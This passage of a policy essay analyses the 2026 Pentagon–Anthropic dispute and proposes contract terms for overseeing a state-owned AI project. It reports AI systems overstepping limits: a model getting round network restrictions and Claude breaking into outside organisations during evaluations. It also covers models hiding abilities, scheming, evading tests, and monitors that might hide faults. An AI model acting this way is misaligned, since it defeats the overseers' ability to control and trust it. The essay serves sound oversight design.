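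The Pentagon objected to a private company restricting what the armed forces could lawfully do. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

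On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a *supply chain risk*, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Participants in the 2025 workshop had thought legal compulsion unlikely because the political climate did not support it, but they were considering the development of a new system, not the terms for using an existing one.

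Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the label official on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael was still exchanging contract wording with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

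Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California gave the company a preliminary victory on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the "supply chain risk" label. It weighed its reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

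The final rulings split the same way, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic fits the definition | No, because it was openly enforcing contract terms in good faith | Yes, because training a model to refuse tasks can "manipulate" how it works, whatever the motive |
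| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | The label and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work for it |

The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change a model or shut it down once it was running on military systems. The government had largely dropped its claim to the contrary, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

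The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. One refusal in 2025 affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

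Both accounts of the technology can be true, because Anthropic can't access a model on a military network but decides how to train its replacement. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which makes an unwanted refusal less likely, but one could still occur in a situation that nobody tested.

The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in knowing what its software would do, and even the California court accepted that it could choose another supplier. Excluding the company as a security risk is a much harsher response to a disagreement over terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. A contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or could be designated a security risk.

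In the nuclear cases, the usual fear was that an operator would neglect a safeguard the owner wanted. In this case, the developer wanted the limits and its customer, the Pentagon, treated them as the danger. State ownership would strengthen the Pentagon's position, because if it owned the weights it could hire another company to retrain the model. The majority's concern would remain, since whoever trained the model would still influence what it refused to do.

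On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The California injunction does not lift the label that the Washington court upheld, and that label was still in force in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse a rehearing because the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case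 Next?*, 2026).

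## Writing safety commitments into a contract to build a state-owned AI system

The leading AI companies already publish *safety frameworks*, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they intend to take. A government that hired a developer to build its AI system could attach one of these frameworks to the contract and require the developer to follow it, instead of writing its own safety terms. The protection this gives depends on what the company has promised and who can change the promise.

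### What a developer promises in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the company's fifth version of the year. Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. It also sets itself safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The policy recommends much stronger precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

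Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's corporate structure. Neither decision requires the agreement of anyone outside that structure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It kept a narrower promise: if it alone has a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development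 as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

An earlier change was harder to notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it trained a model at its third level of danger, it would define the fourth, including warning signs to test for. It revised this promise in 2024, and in May 2025 it released a third-level model without detailed warning signs for the fourth level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found the change in a marked-up file but not in the main version history.

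The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives these frameworks some legal force. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. The state can punish a developer for breaking these rules, but not for replacing its framework with a weaker one, provided the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

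The same problem would arise in a contract that required the developer to follow its framework "as amended", because the developer's board could rewrite the owner's safety terms. But a framework fixed on the day of signing could be out of date within months. The owner would do better to copy the important promises into the contract and let the developer strengthen them freely, but weaken them only with the consent of an outside body.

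### When the owner wants the promise waived

The owner can enforce a safety commitment that is written into the contract, but may also want it dropped. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that the Pentagon memo that demanded "any lawful use" also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that the memo's strategy combines broad powers to waive rules with a shrinking workforce to judge when waivers are safe.

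Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite state pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon, though it could afford to lose the customer. That same week, it dropped its promise to pause.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's exclusion. The wording it disclosed permits any lawful use and sets limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a ban on "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman points out that a contractor who disagrees with the government's interpretation usually has to keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals seem to use *other transaction agreements*, which fall outside the main purchasing rules, so the parties have to write their own dispute procedure.

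Tillipman thinks OpenAI's best protection may be technical. The company runs the model on cloud computers and controls the software that can block forbidden uses. A developer of a state-owned system would lose this protection if the state held both the computers and the weights.

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that purchasing lets a state turn legal and policy aims into specific technical requirements before anyone uses the system. Contracts work well for requiring tests or records that the state wants, but badly for restraining the state itself, because it can agree with the developer to remove the restraint.

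California could not easily step in either. Its law excludes lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. Federal courts have also limited what a state can demand of federal contractors. In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that set a stricter cleanup standard than the Energy Department's plan for a contaminated site. In *The Geo Group v. Newsom* (2022), it held that a state ban on private detention centres would give California a "virtual power of review" over federal decisions. A California order to pause a federal training run would probably meet the same objection, unless Congress allowed it, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1992.

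European law may not help either. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally.

Congress would therefore have to create the outside enforcer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for a model. The contract could then bar the owner from waiving listed safety terms without the board's consent.

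Hastings-Woodhouse based the proposals on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues drew theirs from more than 20 legal texts and from the rules for other hazardous products, such as biological agents and pesticides. Neither work reports a trial of its proposals. Some of the features have long been used in factories and nuclear agencies, but nobody has tested the whole set on a state AI project.

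### Reports and safety cases

Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical staff to report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model shows an ability on a set list, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rises by a set multiple. In 2025, the increase in effective compute that called for new tests was twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that stops the work, so that the board has time to act.

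These thresholds are hard to define. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was much of the reason. But Anthropic's threshold covers progress across all abilities, measured against the rate expected without significant help from AI. A developer and an owner who both wanted to continue could easily agree that METR's figure did not count, so the contract has to name someone else to decide whether a threshold has been met.

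*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information developers should report into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage matters because developers now use unreleased models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint or periodic audit can capture the risk from a model that can change other systems' code and launch training runs.

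The contract should also cover near misses. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and normally gives the developer 15 days to report it. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

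Before each major step, the developer would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time, and the project would wait if the developer could not make the case.

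Stix and colleagues would add a test for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. But a model may be able to detect a test and behave well until it ends. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. An owner that signs such a clause should therefore allow time and money for pauses from the start.

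### The power to stop

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. The colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the question would go to the board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

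Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power, and the Los Alamos contract gives one to workers who see an imminent danger. The main objection is that a saboteur could keep stopping the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but thinks an immediate halt is safer because some dangers might develop within minutes. A mistaken halt is also cheap if it is short. At $25 million a month, the figure in the invented contract below, an hour's halt costs about $35,000.

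The order also has to work in practice. In September 2026 an OpenAI model got round the network restrictions its safety case relied on, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A contract could set a maximum time for stopping a run and require unannounced drills.

### Evaluators and dissenters

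Anthropic's policy has useful rules for choosing outside reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, should not depend on it for their survival, and can publish criticism. But Anthropic picks them, with the trust's approval, and is required to commission a full review only in certain cases, such as when it has heavily redacted a report on a highly capable model. METR's study of the company was also by invitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law that would place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

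On a state-owned project, the evaluators' funding would need to come from outside both the developer and the programme office. If the programme office paid them, they would be no more independent than the shuttle programme's safety officers. Congress could fund them through a separate budget, for several years at a time. The contract would need to guarantee them access to unreleased models, logs and staff, and let them run tests that the developer has not seen.

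Employees may notice a danger before any evaluator does. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that has to resolve concerns as well as record them. The proposal is based on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines a technical objection, and the employee can appeal. On the AI project, a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to remain anonymous.

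Secrecy could leave little to discuss through the channel. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, but need-to-know rules on a classified project could reduce that number to a handful. The contract could require that the reports be shown to a minimum number of cleared people who do not manage the project. Whistleblower law would also need to change, because it requires a safety report to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when an AI system has not yet done any harm. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

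### Who holds the weights

A contract can easily assign ownership of a model's weights, but custody is harder to assign because the people who train the model need access to it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Companies are trying to protect them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

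Keeping the weights in a state data centre would protect them from some thieves, but it would also let the owner retrain the model and remove its safeguards. If the developer kept the only working copy, it could withhold the system from the owner. One solution is to divide the keys among the owner, the developer and the board, so that any two could unlock the weights. The contract should prevent the owner and the developer from copying or retraining the model without the board. It should also treat a retrained model as a new one that needs its own safety case.

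The contract must also cover what the developer takes from the project. The developer might use the state's model to train a cheaper commercial one, or reuse a method it discovered at public expense. When the contract ends, the owner can make the developer certify that it has deleted its copies, but cannot prove that none remain. To hire a replacement, the owner would also need the training code, data and test results, because a new developer could not learn how to build the next model from the weights alone.

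### Who pays for the damage

The nuclear indemnity covers only nuclear accidents, so Congress would have to decide what protection an AI developer gets. Congress could improve on the nuclear version by letting the state reclaim compensation from a developer that concealed a warning or ignored an order to stop, and by making the developer pay for the first part of any damage.

If the developer sells a similar model to other customers, victims may not know which copy caused the harm. The indemnity should cover only the state's system, or taxpayers would be insuring the company's commercial business. The logs would have to show which system acted, so the contract should require the developer to keep them for years and store a copy with the board.

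### A $500 million fee and a warning

In a hypothetical contract, the owner reimburses the developer's costs and offers a $500 million fee. $300 million of the fee (60 per cent) depends on the system reaching a capability milestone, and the other $200 million is fixed. Each month of delay reduces the milestone payment by $25 million.

Shortly before the milestone, one of the developer's own tests suggests that the model is hiding some of its abilities. The owner doesn't know about the result. The developer can report it and pause for four months to investigate, or say nothing and carry on. The example rests on these assumptions:

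- There is a 10 per cent chance that a serious fault will stop the project before the milestone if the developer carries on. It would then lose the $300 million.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that the owner will discover the hidden test result. This includes every case in which the fault stops the project.
- The four-month pause fixes the fault, and the developer then reaches the milestone.
- The developer cares only about its expected fee and pays nothing for harm to other people.

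Under the plain milestone fee, pausing leaves the developer with $500 million − 4 × $25 million = $400 million. Carrying on is worth 0.9 × $500 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $470 million.

If the fee continues during an approved pause, the deadline moves back by four months and the developer receives the full $500 million. If the penalty for concealment is instead loss of the whole fee, staying silent is worth only 0.7 × $500 million = $350 million.

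| Fee design | Report and pause | Say nothing | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain milestone fee | $400m | $470m | Silence, by $70m |
| Fee continues during an approved pause | $500m | $470m | Pausing, by $30m |
| Plain milestone fee, forfeited for concealment | $400m | $350m | Pausing, by $50m |
| Fee continues, and is forfeited for concealment | $500m | $350m | Pausing, by $150m |

Under the plain fee, the developer would accept a pause of little more than a month. With the threat of forfeiture and a 30 per cent chance of discovery, it would accept up to six months. If that chance falls below 20 per cent, the developer would not accept even the four-month pause. The most serious warnings may take the longest to investigate, and forfeiture alone is less likely to secure those longer pauses.

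Continuing to pay the fee during the pause removes this limit but requires approval. The developer again does better to say nothing if it expects the owner to refuse to pay for more than about five weeks of the pause. It would also do better to say nothing if the pause delayed a commercial product and cost it more than $7.5 million a month in lost sales, which is a small margin for a company with other business.

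Paying the fee during a pause also gives the developer an incentive to raise false alarms. A developer six months behind schedule could save $150 million by finding a reason for a six-month pause. The independent evaluators should therefore decide whether to approve each pause, because the developer may want too many and the owner too few.

Combining both terms works best in this example, but the penalty for concealment could discourage the developer from looking for problems, since a company that never runs a test has no result to hide. The contract would therefore have to specify the tests, require the evaluators to repeat some of them, and set a short deadline for reporting a worrying result. The developer should not lose its whole fee for an honest mistake in interpreting a test.

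### Real pauses under commercial pressure

AI companies have recently paused work without any such contract. After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively and called for common standards that would not put careful companies at a disadvantage.

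On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay.

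Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company had told investors about a delay of more than a month, as a business risk, before it listed its shares. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

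Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not panic, but the rise is weak evidence of how they judged the pause, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The two companies' pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up time for safety. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would act under a contract with $300 million at stake, since both companies set their own terms and could end the pause when they chose. Amodei argues that only a law can make the whole industry comply.

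### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can measure a radiation dose and calculate whether a chain reaction could start. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable figure and no settled method for calculating one. Basic accident statistics are also missing, and California will not publish its first yearly summary of critical incidents until 2027. A clause requiring an "acceptable" level of risk would therefore be much more open to dispute in an AI contract than in a reactor contract.

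Plutonium is also easier to track, because if some disappears, what remains weighs less. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original unchanged. The owner could not then regain control by seizing the site or replacing the operator. Custody therefore matters more for AI, and failures are harder to fix.

Most of the staff at Los Alamos would stay if another operator took over, but AI researchers could leave for a rival company, taking with them methods that nobody had written down. Unlike Triad, the developer also has other customers. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the hypothetical fee of $500 million is about 0.6 per cent of that. A fee large enough to dominate a nuclear operator's decisions might hardly affect an AI company's, especially if the state project was delaying its next commercial model.

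Speed is another difference. NNSA grades its operators once a year, whereas Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November 2026, less than seven weeks apart. A yearly review of a developer working at that pace would examine models it had already replaced. Checks would have to follow each new model or large increase in computing power, which would require evaluators who could keep up.

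No company was competing to build the same warheads while the Los Alamos plutonium facility was closed for four years. A state that owned an AI system and feared a foreign rival would find it hard to accept a pause of even a few months. A single national project could end the race between domestic companies, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, but not the race with other countries.

### What is easier to check

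AI is in some ways easier to inspect, because a computer can record every instruction a model receives and every action it takes, whereas much of what happens in a plutonium building leaves no record. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. An owner could require the same logs and send a copy to the evaluators as the work happens. The forfeiture clause depends on discovering concealment, which these logs would make more likely.

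Evaluators can also repeat a test thousands of times, change one condition and run it again. Several teams can examine identical copies of a model at once. Engineers can often recreate the conditions in which a model misbehaved, whereas nobody can safely repeat a plutonium accident to find out what caused it.

These advantages help only if someone uses them. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. The evidence was in the records, but the company found it only when it went back to look. People cannot read logs on that scale, so inspectors will need AI to search them, and they will have to check that this AI does not miss or hide the same faults. The contract should therefore let the evaluators choose their own monitoring system and test it regularly with planted examples of misconduct.
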